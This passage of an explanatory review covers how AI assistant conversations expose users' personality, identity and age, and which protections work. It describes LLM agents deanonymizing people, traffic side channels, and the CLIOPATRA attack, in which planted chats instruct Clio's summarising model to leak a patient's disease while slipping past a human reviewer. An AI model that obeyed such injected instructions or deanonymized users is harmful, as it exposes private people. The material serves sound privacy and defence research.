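*Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello et al., 2026) reports similar results with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model held 20 short conversations with each participant, built around questions such as whether they would rather spend time alone or call a friend after an exhausting day. Correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion and averaged 0.46. Only 33 people took part, so the true correlation for extraversion could be as low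 as about 0.3 or as high as 0.8, and the ranking of the traits is uncertain.

Participants rated the chatbot's and the questionnaire's profiles as equally accurate, at about 4 out of 5. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy because people tend to accept vague and flattering descriptions of themselves. Matšenas and colleagues also call three traits "statistically equivalent" between the two methods because they found no significant difference. With 33 participants, the study could easily miss a real difference, as the researchers acknowledge for conscientiousness.

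Models can also infer personality from personal stories, though results vary. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues had seven commercial models score personality from people's streams of thought and video diaries, and the scores converged with self-reports. But *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), which used 555 interviews about recent emotional and social experiences, found only weak agreement between model scores and a ten-item questionnaire. The questionnaire may explain part of the difference, since ten items give a noisier score than 50 or 60.

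### Personality from real ChatGPT histories

Laboratory chats are short, and people who know they are in a study may behave differently. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) instead collected 62,090 existing ChatGPT conversations from 668 users, about 93 per user. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, to sort the users into three classes on each personality trait.

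The models did better than random "in multiple cases", which implies that in others they did not. In the abstract's example, they predicted extraversion from conversations about relationships and personal reflection with 44% higher accuracy than the baseline. If the three classes were equal in size, the baseline would be 33% and the model's accuracy 48%, slightly better than the 45% Mønsted and colleagues got from phone data for the same trait. This is one result from many combinations of trait and subject, and probably among the best.

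*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the highest accuracy for any trait was 61%. Guessing among three equal classes would give 33%, but the article doesn't mention that there were three classes, so a reader might think 61% is little better than a coin toss. The article also reports that agreeableness and emotional stability were the easiest traits to predict, conscientiousness was the hardest, and accuracy improved with longer histories. That improvement is a good reason not to treat Peters and colleagues' 0.12 as a limit for someone who has used an assistant for years.

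This order is nearly the reverse of what the phone studies found. Agreeableness was the hardest trait to predict from phones, and the Danish data predicted only extraversion. The difference makes some sense, because kindness and worry show more in how people write than in when they are online. But one study can't establish that difference, and the failures to replicate in phone research are a reason to wait for a second study.

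Cögendez and colleagues consider the risk to any one person small but the risk at large scale serious, for instance if someone used the profiles to spread propaganda. As with the phone data, profiles this inaccurate are more useful for addressing large groups than for judging individuals.

### Identifying people from text without names

The provider usually knows who its users are. A third party that gets conversations without names has to work out who wrote them, and AI agents have made this much easier.

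In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They had a language model summarise each person's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

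Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that these people were easier to find than most, because someone who links to LinkedIn isn't trying to hide. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should still carry over to other people. Even if it does, a smaller share of the agent's answers will be correct when fewer of the people are easy to find. If an attacker had 1,000 anonymous profiles and only 100 belonged to people as easy to find as those in the test, the agent would name about 67 of those 100 correctly. If it also named the wrong person for 7% of all the profiles, as in the test, it would make about 70 errors, and more than half of its answers would be wrong. An attacker could avoid some of these errors by keeping only the answers in which the agent is most confident.

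Conversations with an AI provide a more direct test. In 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which its model had asked people how they used AI at work, with some identifying details removed. Lermen and colleagues had an agent try to identify 33 scientists who had described their past research, and it proposed names for 11. The researchers judged nine of these to be correct, but nobody has the true names to check against.

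In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) searched all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Because they also lacked the interviewees' true names, they built a test with known answers. They found 822 people who had answered questions publicly on Reddit and linked to their own web pages. A language model then wrote a fictional interview with each person, based on those pages but with names and other direct identifiers removed. Volunteers who read a mix of real and fictional interviews could not tell them apart.

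The best five of 15 model configurations each identified 47% to 48% of these people. These included both commercial models and freely downloadable ones, which no company can monitor or switch off. Three downloadable models identified 15% to 28% without searching the web, from what they had learned in training.

The gap between 48% and 3.4% arises mostly because everyone in the artificial set had a public profile, while most people who talk to a chatbot about their work do not. The 3.4% figure is closer to the risk for an ordinary person with one conversation, though it counts only matches that Wen and Li could verify.

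Masking the remaining names of companies, places and other entities gave little protection to people who were already identifiable. In a sample of such interviews, at least one of the models still identified the person in 85.3% of them. For the six strongest configurations, answers the models marked as high confidence were correct 89% to 97% of the time, compared with 18% to 45% for all answers. An attacker with a million conversations could therefore keep only the high-confidence answers and have a list of names that is mostly correct.

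### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

In January 2026, OpenAI began routinely estimating which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists four signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, usage patterns over time, and "typical times of day when someone is active". The company's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics a person talks about.

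OpenAI's system therefore uses times of activity, as in Park and colleagues' timestamp view. A carrier can also see when a phone contacts ChatGPT, so it could in principle try to infer age from the same signal. But OpenAI doesn't disclose how much each signal contributes, and timing may add little to a stated age and a list of topics. The system suggests that OpenAI finds timing useful, but it doesn't show that timing alone can reveal a user's age.

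If the system estimates that a user may be under 18, it moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, which limits violent, sexual and some other sensitive content. In *ChatGPT for Teens*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI automatically enrols every under-18 account it can detect. The estimate can override the date of birth the user gave, and it can change later, so an adult may lose the adult version after months of using it.

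OpenAI gives no error rate in either document, so readers can't tell how many adults the system misplaces, but the number could be large. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the system correctly flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of adults. It would flag 45 adults, so a third of the accounts in the teen version would belong to adults. OpenAI said in January that it chooses the safer version when it is unsure, which protects more teenagers but misplaces more adults.

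Zaman and Garimella's results give some idea of the likely errors, though they used a different model and their study included no minors. About 40% of the users their model placed in the youngest bracket, 18 to 24, were older. Adults interested in new technology were especially likely to seem young.

An adult moved to the teen version can appeal at any time through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days and sends OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting the user's age. The appeal is simple, but it requires much more sensitive data than the guess it corrects was based on. Users can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction.

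### Conversations and advertising

Age prediction also affects advertising, since OpenAI shows no ads in accounts it believes belong to minors. In January 2026, it announced that it would test ads for adults in the free and cheapest paid versions of ChatGPT in the United States. It said it would match ads to the conversation, keep conversations private from advertisers and never sell them user data. Users could turn off personalisation.

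In December 2025, Meta began using people's conversations with Meta AI to select the posts and advertisements they see on its platforms, though not at first in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. It said it would not use conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation to choose advertisements. Anthropic said in February 2026 that Claude would remain free of advertising.

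A promise not to share conversations with advertisers limits what outsiders receive, but the provider still has to analyse each conversation to choose an advertisement. A click may also tell the advertiser what the user was discussing. If a company pays to appear in conversations about debt, it can assume that most people who click its advertisement have been discussing debt.

Zaman and Garimella worry that companies will use inferred profiles to decide who sees offers of credit, jobs or housing. This is a prediction, since they did not study any advertising system. The error patterns in their study make it plausible, because a system that mistakes women in technical work for men could show them the wrong jobs without anyone noticing.

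### How others obtain the logs

A court can force a provider to keep conversations and hand them over, as happened in the copyright suit that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI and Microsoft. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had deleted. The general duty to preserve new conversations ended that September, but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the news organisations suing the company a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

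The court's confidentiality rules protect users more than the removal of names does, because they restrict who may read the sample and for what purpose. Random sampling also helps because it separates most people's chats from the rest of their history, whereas Zaman and Garimella had a person's whole history. Someone who described an unusual job in a single chat could still be identifiable, as 43 of Anthropic's interviewees were.

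Logs also leak by accident. In March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations, which exposed topics but not the text. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the Internet could access a DeepSeek database containing chat histories. A leak like DeepSeek's lacks the safeguards of a court-ordered sample, where names are removed first and a judge controls who reads it.

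Users sometimes publish conversations without fully realising it. ChatGPT lets people share a chat through a link, and for a time it also offered a checkbox that let search engines find the chat. In the summer of 2025, people found thousands of these chats through Google, some of them very personal. OpenAI removed the option and worked to get the chats out of search results.

### Inferred data in EU law

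The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives special protection to data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade-union membership, health, sex life or sexual orientation. Companies may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted "reveal" to include inferences. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that publishing the name of someone's spouse or partner can reveal sexual orientation, and so falls under the special rules. In a 2023 case about Meta, it applied the same rules to records of visits to websites on sensitive subjects, whether or not the inference is correct. In 2024 it held that an online order for medicines counts as health data even if the customer may have bought them for someone else.

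By that reasoning, a provider that infers a user's religion or illness from conversations is handling sensitive data, even if the user never stated either and the inference is wrong. The main traits in the traffic studies (personality, gender, age, education and occupation) are not on the list, so a profile of them is ordinary personal data, with less protection, unless it also reveals a trait that is on the list. People still have a right to see such data and, in many cases, to object to its use. They also have some protection against fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as a refusal of credit.

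Given these rulings, Zaman and Garimella go too far when they write, citing the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, that the GDPR offers virtually no protection against inferred data. But they are right that the protection is weak in practice, because people can hardly contest an inference they don't know a company has made.

Under the GDPR, a log without names is still personal data if anyone could identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and available technology. In 2025, the Court of Justice added that the same records can be personal data for the company that holds the key to the names but not for a recipient who has no realistic way to identify anyone. Guessing that an unnamed user is a woman doesn't identify her, so Zaman and Garimella's experiment alone doesn't show that a log without names is still personal data. Lermen and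 colleagues' experiment is more relevant, because if an agent can identify a person for less than $4, a recipient can no longer easily argue that identification would cost too much.

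## Protections for assistant users and the evidence for them

Most protections hide one kind of data from one observer. A VPN stops a café's Wi-Fi operator from seeing that a customer uses ChatGPT, but OpenAI still receives the customer's messages. Deleting a chat eventually removes the text from OpenAI's records, but it does not remove packet times that a carrier may have stored.

### VPNs and Tor

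A VPN hides the assistant's domain name from the carrier and mixes the assistant's packets with those of other apps, which should make topics harder to recognise, though how much harder is unknown for chatbots. A VPN may not be enough to protect users of voice assistants, because *PriVA-C* (Ahmed, Sabir and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which an attack that recognises spoken commands still worked through a home VPN.

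Tor users don't have to trust one company with both their IP address and their destination, but Shadbeh and colleagues found that an observer near the user can still recognise some web pages. Tor and VPNs both hide the user's IP address from the assistant's provider, but this offers little protection if the user then logs in.

### Relays that separate the person from the request

Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP) is a protocol that keeps the provider from learning who sent a request. The phone encrypts the request with the provider's public key and sends it to a relay that another company runs. The relay sees the phone's IP address but can't read the request. It forwards the request from its own address, so the provider can read the request but doesn't see the phone's IP address. The answer returns the same way. Apple, Google and Meta use such relays for some of their AI features.

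The arrangement fails if the two companies compare records. It can also fail if the provider gives one person a unique public key, because any request encrypted with that key must then come from that person. Trail of Bits' audit *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists a weakness of this type, in which key changes could reveal users' identities, and rates it medium severity.

Someone who can watch both sides of a relay can also try to use timing to match each request going in with one coming out. In its review of Google's service, NCC Group (2025), a security company, found timing side channels in the relay that might unmask users. Google rated the risk as low because the traffic of many users adds noise, according to The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025). The amount of noise depends on how busy the relay is. If it forwards 1,000 requests a second and an observer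 can match times to within 10 milliseconds, about ten outgoing requests could match each incoming one. At 10 requests a second, usually only the correct one could.

A relay doesn't change the size or timing of a request or its answer, so someone on the user's Wi-Fi can still record sizes and times. Only padding or a change in the sending pattern can disguise them.

### A padding example

Suppose speculative decoding releases the seven tokens of the earlier answer "Rest your knee for two days." in four messages, each with 120 bytes of other data.

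| Message | Rest your | knee | for two days | . | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Bytes without padding | 129 | 125 | 133 | 121 | 508 |
| Bytes with every token padded to 16 | 152 | 136 | 168 | 136 | 592 |
| Bytes with every message padded to 184 | 184 | 184 | 184 | 184 | 736 |

Padding every token to 16 bytes adds 17% to the data and hides word lengths. But an observer can subtract 120 from each packet's size and divide by 16 to get the number of tokens in each packet, such as 2, 1, 3, 1. These counts reflect how predictable each part of the answer was. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) tested this case and found that an observer could still identify prompts with more than 50% accuracy.

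Padding every message to 184 bytes adds 45% to the traffic and makes the sizes useless to an observer, who can still count and time the messages. To hide the timing, the server could send one padded message every 80 milliseconds until the answer ends, as Carlini and Nasr proposed. The observer could then learn only the answer's duration. If answers last up to 80 seconds, there are 1,000 possible message counts, which reveal at most about 10 bits of information. If the server keeps sending empty messages until the next multiple of 20 seconds, only four durations are possible, which reveal at most 2 bits.

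The empty messages come after the answer, so the user doesn't wait for them. If durations are spread evenly, the empty messages add about a quarter to the traffic, and the longest answer is still only 184 kilobytes, less than many photos. Constant-rate sending therefore adds much less traffic for text than for web pages or audio, at least in absolute terms.

Providers have mostly chosen random padding, which is weaker because its total over many messages is predictable. Suppose an answer has 300 messages and 1,500 characters, and the server adds between 0 and 31 random bytes to each message. The padding totals 4,650 bytes on average, with a standard deviation of 160 bytes. An observer who subtracts the average can estimate the length of the whole answer to within about 10%, and knows the exact number of messages. This may be why random padding lowered the score of McDonald and Bar Or's classifier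 by less than five points.

### Traffic shaping, measured on a voice assistant

Traffic shaping changes the rate and size of packets to hide a pattern. Pouryousef and colleagues argue that a defence for language models has to shape the whole profile of the traffic, because their classifiers combined sizes, times and bursts. They leave such a scheme to future work, but they did test rewording the prompts, which lowered the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. This doesn't show whether rewording would hide the topic, since a reworded question about a rash still gets an answer about a rash.

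Ahmed and colleagues ran the most complete recent test of traffic shaping on any assistant, using Amazon's Alexa. They played it 100 spoken commands, 100 times each, and recorded the traffic. The better of two published attacks recognised 88% of the commands, compared with 1% for guessing. They then simulated several older defences, mostly designed for websites, and their own scheme, PriVA-C. In every case they let the attacker train on traffic protected by the defence being tested, which is the right test because an attacker can usually collect such traffic.

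WTF-PAD inserts dummy packets during gaps in traffic. BuFLO and Tamaraw send packets of fixed size at fixed rates, and DynaFlow adjusts the rate while sending. The table shows results for each defense at its strongest setting against the better attack, except in the last row, which uses a setting that compromises between protection and overhead.

| Defence | Commands recognised | Added data | Average delay per packet |
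| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88% | 0% | 0 s |
| WTF-PAD | 70% | 84% | 0 s |
| Tamaraw | 16% | 330% | 0.81 s |
| DynaFlow | 12% | 196% | 4.11 s |
| BuFLO | 10% | 1,003% | 0.45 s |
| PriVA-C, all traffic | 13% | 156% | 3.21 s |
| PriVA-C, Amazon's main voice server only | 20% | 76% | 0.80 s |

PriVA-C treats the parts of an exchange separately. While the user speaks, the device sends audio at a steady rate for at least a set time, such as eight seconds, and then continues to the next two-second mark. The server pads its reply in the same way. Longer exchanges, such as a quiz or a podcast, get a constant stream in both directions. PriVA-C adds about a fifth less data and delay than DynaFlow and gives almost the same protection.

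The version in the last row matters most in practice because Amazon could introduce it without routing everything through a proxy. About 65% of the commands contacted only Amazon's main voice server. Most of the others also contacted an outside server whose name identified the command, such as a CNBC address for CNBC news. Shaping can't hide those names.

Ahmed and colleagues also built a working prototype. On real traffic, the attack recognised 17% of commands with everything protected and 26% with only the main server protected, both somewhat higher than in the simulations. In a user test, 25 people tried three commands each on the ordinary Alexa and on three protected versions. The version in the last row of the table scored 4.24 out of 5 for lack of noticeable delay, the same as the ordinary Alexa, while a version that used less data scored 2.84. The volunteers tried only versions that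 protect just the main server, so the 4.24 rating applies to a setup in which the attack recognised 20% of commands in simulation and 26% on real traffic, not to the one behind the 13% in the paper's abstract.

Lower-overhead defences have a poor record. *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage* (2026) cites a re-examination of nine supposedly efficient website defences, most of which failed against newer classifiers. It also cites a defence that beat seven attacks 97% of the time with less than 2% more data. This defence works by confusing the classifiers, and Ahmed and colleagues warn that defences of this type often work only against particular attacks.

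Zhang and colleagues found in their NetEcho attacks that an app built on a protected model can undo the protection. Traffic shaping for a chatbot therefore also has to cover the last stretch of the connection, from the app to the user.

### Sealed hardware and how a phone checks it

A provider normally has to read a message to answer it. Three companies have built services meant to process the text without letting anyone at the company see it. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, Meta uses Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025.

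Meta relies on trusted execution environments (TEEs), hardware that encrypts a program's memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Google combines isolated virtual machines and encrypted memory with a ban on logging in to the machines that run the model. Apple's original design uses Apple's own chips and gives staff no privileged access to a running server. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* also requires that no personal data remain after the response, even in logs.

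A user can't see any of this, so the phone checks it through attestation. When the server starts, its hardware computes a hash of the software it loads, a short value that changes if anyone alters the software. The server also creates a public key and a private key, and keeps the private one inside the sealed area. The hardware then signs a statement containing the hash and the public key, using a signing key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.

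The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software. If both checks pass, it encrypts the request with the public key in the statement. Only a server that runs the approved software holds the matching private key, so a server with altered software can't decrypt the request. Google Cloud describes the same order for its own customers, with the app sending its prompt only after this check.

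Attestation establishes which program is running, but someone still has to examine that program to find out whether it deletes the data. Apple publishes the compiled software and lets researchers run it. However, *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) points out that Apple has released only part of the source code and that outsiders can't rebuild the software to check that it matches the source.

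### What auditors and attackers have found

Trail of Bits found 28 issues in Meta's system before launch, eight of them high-severity. One was that the attestation didn't prove it was recent. An attacker who had once broken into a server and copied its keys could have kept presenting an old attestation. The usual remedy is for the phone to send a random number that the hardware must include in the attestation it signs.

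NCC Group found another 21 issues in a separate audit, according to heise online's *Writing Help*. According to Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), several of the flaws undermined WhatsApp's privacy model, and Meta has patched them all. Trail of Bits concludes that any input the hardware doesn't measure can become a vulnerability. An audit this thorough would probably find many flaws in any new system, so the number found here is no reason to think Meta's system is worse than the others.

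Independent checks of Google's system have been less extensive. NCC Group reviewed it between April and September 2025 but reported that its coverage of several parts was limited, including the relay where it found the timing problem. Google says that NCC Group validated the design and that deeper independent verification will come later.

Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and an iPhone without Apple's help. The devices used the protocol that Apple describes, but the researchers found faults in its tokens. These tokens prove that a phone may use the service without revealing whose it is. A phone first gets a long-lived token, then exchanges it for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs both kinds blindly, so it can later recognise its signature but cannot tell which phone it signed for. In the tests, one-time tokens worked between two and five times, and Apple's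 servers accepted tokens from two different devices in the same request.

A more serious finding is that each one-time token contains a value computed from the long-lived token, so anyone who has both tokens and a random number called the salt can link requests from the same device. Apple gives all three only to the server that processes the request. That server receives the long-lived token with every request, so it could link a device's requests even without the salt if it kept records. The protection against profiling therefore depends heavily on the server deleting each request, which Dittmar and colleagues note that cryptography cannot enforce. They found no evidence that Apple stores requests.

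Attacks on the hardware are a separate danger. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used equipment that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's sealed hardware, including a key that an Intel machine uses to sign attestations. The attack required physical access to the server, which data centre staff have but remote hackers don't.

This matters more now that Apple is extending its service to Google's data centres, which use Intel processors and NVIDIA chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two precautions. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable, add-only ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in the fleet, so nobody can quietly change or remove an entry. For components that could leak data, the attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent companies, so stealing one company's key would not be enough to forge it.

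The operator may also be able to work out the words without breaking the encryption, by watching which places in memory the program visits. To turn a token into text, a model's software looks it up in a table, and each entry has its own place in memory. *OTRO* (2026) proposes a way to scramble these visits and pads every table entry to the length of the longest one. *SNPeek*, a tool that records such visits on AMD hardware, has been useful for testing real programs whose developers had not considered this kind of leak.

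### Whether sealed services still leak size and timing

Securing the server doesn't change the traffic that crosses the user's Wi-Fi. If the service streams its answers a few tokens at a time, packet sizes and timing should reveal as much as they do for any other assistant. The relay only hides which company receives the request. NCC Group's timing attack concerned who sent a request, not its topic. No one seems to have published a test of whether an observer can recognise topics in traffic from any of the three services.

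The risk may be smaller for some features. An email summary could arrive all at once, and Apple had no general chatbot on Private Cloud Compute when Dittmar and colleagues tested it. But Apple says the servers in Google's data centres will handle agents that use tools. Padding barely hides the pauses and bursts in these agents' traffic.

### Models on the phone and what their searches expose

A model that runs on the phone and uses no outside information sends no data, so neither a network observer nor a provider has anything to analyse. On Apple devices, Dittmar and colleagues found that proofreading, rewriting and image generation ran locally, while summaries, tables and suggested email replies went to the cloud. The device selected between the two automatically, without notifying the user, and had no setting to allow only local models.

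The researchers also write that turning on Apple's AI features sends all of a user's emails to the cloud for summaries. But their own list of features shows the Mail app's automatic previews running locally and only the summaries that a user requests going to the cloud.

The advantage of a local model shrinks once it searches the web. Jeong and colleagues tried to reconstruct users' questions to a research agent from the domains it visited. They gave a language model five examples and had it guess 20 new questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the guesses scored 0.77 for the purpose of the question and 0.74 for the type of source it needed, but only 0.52 for its specific subject. The paper's abstract reports that the attack recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" in prompts, a figure that leaves out the score for specific subject. On another set of questions, the first two scores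 fell to about 0.6.

It made little difference whether the agent used GPT-4 or freely downloadable models, because the observer sees the websites and not the model. The score for purpose was 0.77 with GPT-4 and 0.74 with the downloadable models.

Jeong and colleagues tested two kinds of defence. One had the agent ask decoy questions on behalf of invented people, similar to the dummy traffic Li and colleagues tried on campus Wi-Fi. The other steered the agent to general sources or the model's training, so it visited fewer revealing sites. Together they reduced the attack's effectiveness by 29% on average, with little loss of answer quality. If that reduction applied to the score of 0.77, the score would fall to about 0.55, and the attack would still reveal a good deal. A VPN would hide the domains from the carrier more completely, though not from the VPN company. The search engine and any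 other service the agent calls would still receive the text of its requests.

### Deletion, short retention and temporary chats

A third party can only obtain from a provider the data it still has. In 2025, OpenAI's policy was to erase temporary chats, and chats that users had deleted, from its systems within 30 days. Temporary chats also don't appear in the user's history, so someone who gets into the account can't read them there. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep chats for up to five years if the user allowed it to train models on them, and for 30 days otherwise.

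Even 30 days of chats can contain a lot of personal information. Someone who sends ten messages a day sends 300 in that time, and about 100 of them would contain personal information at the rate Zaman and Garimella found in the donated ChatGPT histories they studied. Short retention does prevent a log from growing into a record of several years, which matters because people kept disclosing things at a steady rate. Nobody seems to have measured how much less accurate a profile becomes when the provider keeps one month of chats instead of two years.

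Deletion also protects users only if the provider is legally free to delete. The court order in the *New York Times* case required OpenAI to keep chats that users had already deleted. A service that never stores the text has nothing to preserve, although a court or government could in principle order it to change its software. With attestation, phones would reject the altered software unless the company also approved and published it, in which case researchers could notice the change.

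### Publishing groups instead of conversations

Providers also study how people use their assistants and publish some of the results. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. According to *Clio* (2024), a model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The software then converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.

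A method called k-means then sorts the descriptions into groups. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each description to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. The system drops any group with too few conversations or users. Another model writes a title and two sentences about each remaining group, and a final model checks the result for private details. Analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

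OpenAI's *How People Use ChatGPT* took a similar approach. Automated classifiers sorted the messages, no researcher read them, and the study reported on users' occupations only in groups of at least 100 people.

These measures protect users from people who read the results, but not from the provider, which still has the conversations. Anthropic also runs a separate version of Clio for safety work, and *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* states that a small number of authorised staff can link that version's results back to individual accounts.

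### Group sizes compared with differential privacy

A minimum group size protects someone only if the attacker doesn't know or control the rest of the group. If a group needs 50 conversations and an attacker wrote 49 of them, its summary describes one real person. Subtraction can also reveal information about a single conversation. If a table reports that 70 of a group's 100 conversations showed low frustration and 29 showed medium frustration, the remaining one must have shown high frustration.

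Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on the other records. The method adds randomness to the result, so that adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any outcome:

P(result from data with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(result from data without it) + δ,

and the same holds with the two sides exchanged. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for failure. Suppose ε is 1, δ is zero, and an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that someone's conversation is in the data. After seeing the result, the attacker can be at most e/(1 + e), or 73%, sure. Planting 49 conversations doesn't raise that limit.

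This protection makes results less exact, especially for small groups, and its guarantee covers only the published result. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* describes side channels that engineers found in their own sealed analysis system, which an insider could have used to get around the guarantee.

### Testing Clio with planted conversations

Clio has no such guarantee. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested in *CLIOPATRA* what an attacker could extract from Clio by planting conversations. They ran their own copy of Clio on 1,000 real chats from the public WildChat collection, adding one medical chat at a time from a set of 100 invented patients. The attacker knew the patient's age, gender and one symptom, and tried to learn the disease.

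The attacker writes a chat about a patient with the same details as the real patient, so that the system groups it with the real patient's chat. The planted chat also instructs the summarising model to repeat the disease. The attacker plants 49 copies, and the system publishes a summary only if the real patient's chat brings the group to 50; otherwise it drops the group.

The first column of the table shows how often a language model guessed the disease from the known details alone. The last two columns describe an attacker who answers only when a summary contains the disease.

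| Models running the copy of Clio | Guess without summaries | Attack, always answering | Share answered when confident | Correct when confident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 22% | 34% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemma | 22% | 37% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 22% | 37% | 20% | 100% |
| Qwen | 22% | 71% | 65% | 98% |

The abstract's figure of "up to 65%" comes from Qwen, which Anthropic doesn't use. With Claude, the attacker was certain of the disease for 17 of the 100 patients. These results exclude Clio's final privacy check, which Annamalai and colleagues tested separately and found unreliable. They also made the attack harder to notice by having the summary mention a paper on covid-19 and the disease, a detail that looks harmless to a human reviewer.

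The attack weakens as the dataset grows, because the planted chats are less likely to be grouped with the patient's. With Claude models, an attacker who knew five of a patient's symptoms could get an answer for 26% of patients among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues argue that privacy has to hold for everybody, including those 2%, which is also the standard that differential privacy sets.

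A real attack would also be harder because Anthropic analyses a random sample of conversations. If it takes one in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the patient's chat would have only a 0.1% chance of being included. Multiplied by the 2%, that gives about one chance in 50,000 for any particular person.

### An audit of real summaries

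In 2026, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, use the tool for their own studies. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations, but the researchers received only groups and counts, according to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). Before publishing the results, Anthropic gave them to a privacy group at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify someone from them.

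The group didn't identify anyone, but it linked one summary to a popular open-source project because the summary repeated distinctive wording from the software. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) says the company will substantially raise the minimum group sizes in response.

Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't cover planted conversations. Anthropic considers these possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, since it publishes the dates of a sample only afterwards. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or a friend of one, could know a study's plan in advance, and that malicious users reportedly already send Claude millions of conversations. The audit is good evidence about the risk from someone who only reads the published summaries. Clio relies on the size of the sample and on secrecy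 about its timing to protect against someone who plants conversations, and neither sets a fixed limit on what could leak.

### The protections side by side

In the table, an effect is "measured" if someone has tested it, "argued" if it follows from the design, and "untested" if it is plausible but has no published test. The third party is someone who obtains the provider's logs or, in the last two rows, reads its published statistics.

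| Protection | Network: which service | Network: sizes and times | Provider: identity | Provider: text | Third party |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VPN | Hidden, except from the VPN company (argued) | Voice commands still recognisable (measured); chats (untested) | IP address hidden, account visible (argued) | Visible (argued) | Text remains (argued) |
| Tor | Hidden (argued) | Some web pages still recognisable (measured); chats (untested) | IP address hidden, account visible (argued) | Visible (argued) | Text remains (argued) |
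| OHTTP relay | Relay visible (argued) | Probably exposed (untested) | Hidden if the relay and provider don't cooperate (argued) | Visible without sealed hardware (argued) | No IP addresses in the logs (argued) |
| Random padding | Visible (argued) | Slightly less revealing (measured) | Visible (argued) | Visible (argued) | Text remains (argued) |
| Constant-rate shaping | Visible (argued) | Much less revealing for voice (measured); chats (untested) | Visible (argued) | Visible (argued) | Text remains (argued) |
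| Sealed hardware with a relay | Relay visible (argued) | Probably exposed (untested) | Hidden, apart from flaws in tokens and keys (argued) | Hidden if hardware and software hold (argued) | No stored text (argued) |
| Local model, no web access | Nothing sent (argued) | Nothing sent (argued) | Nothing sent (argued) | Nothing sent (argued) | No logs (argued) |
| Local model with web searches | Websites visible and revealing (measured) | Probably exposed (untested) | Search service sees the IP address (argued) | Search service sees the queries (argued) | Search service's logs remain (argued) |
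| Deletion or short retention | Visible (argued) | Exposed (argued) | Visible (argued) | Visible until deletion (argued) | Less to obtain (argued); effect on profiling (untested) |
| Summaries with minimum group sizes | Visible (argued) | Exposed (argued) | Visible (argued) | Visible (argued) | Nobody identified in one audit, but planted chats exposed some diseases in a copy (measured) |
| Statistics with differential privacy | Visible (argued) | Exposed (argued) | Visible (argued) | Visible (argued) | Leak limited by ε and δ (argued) |
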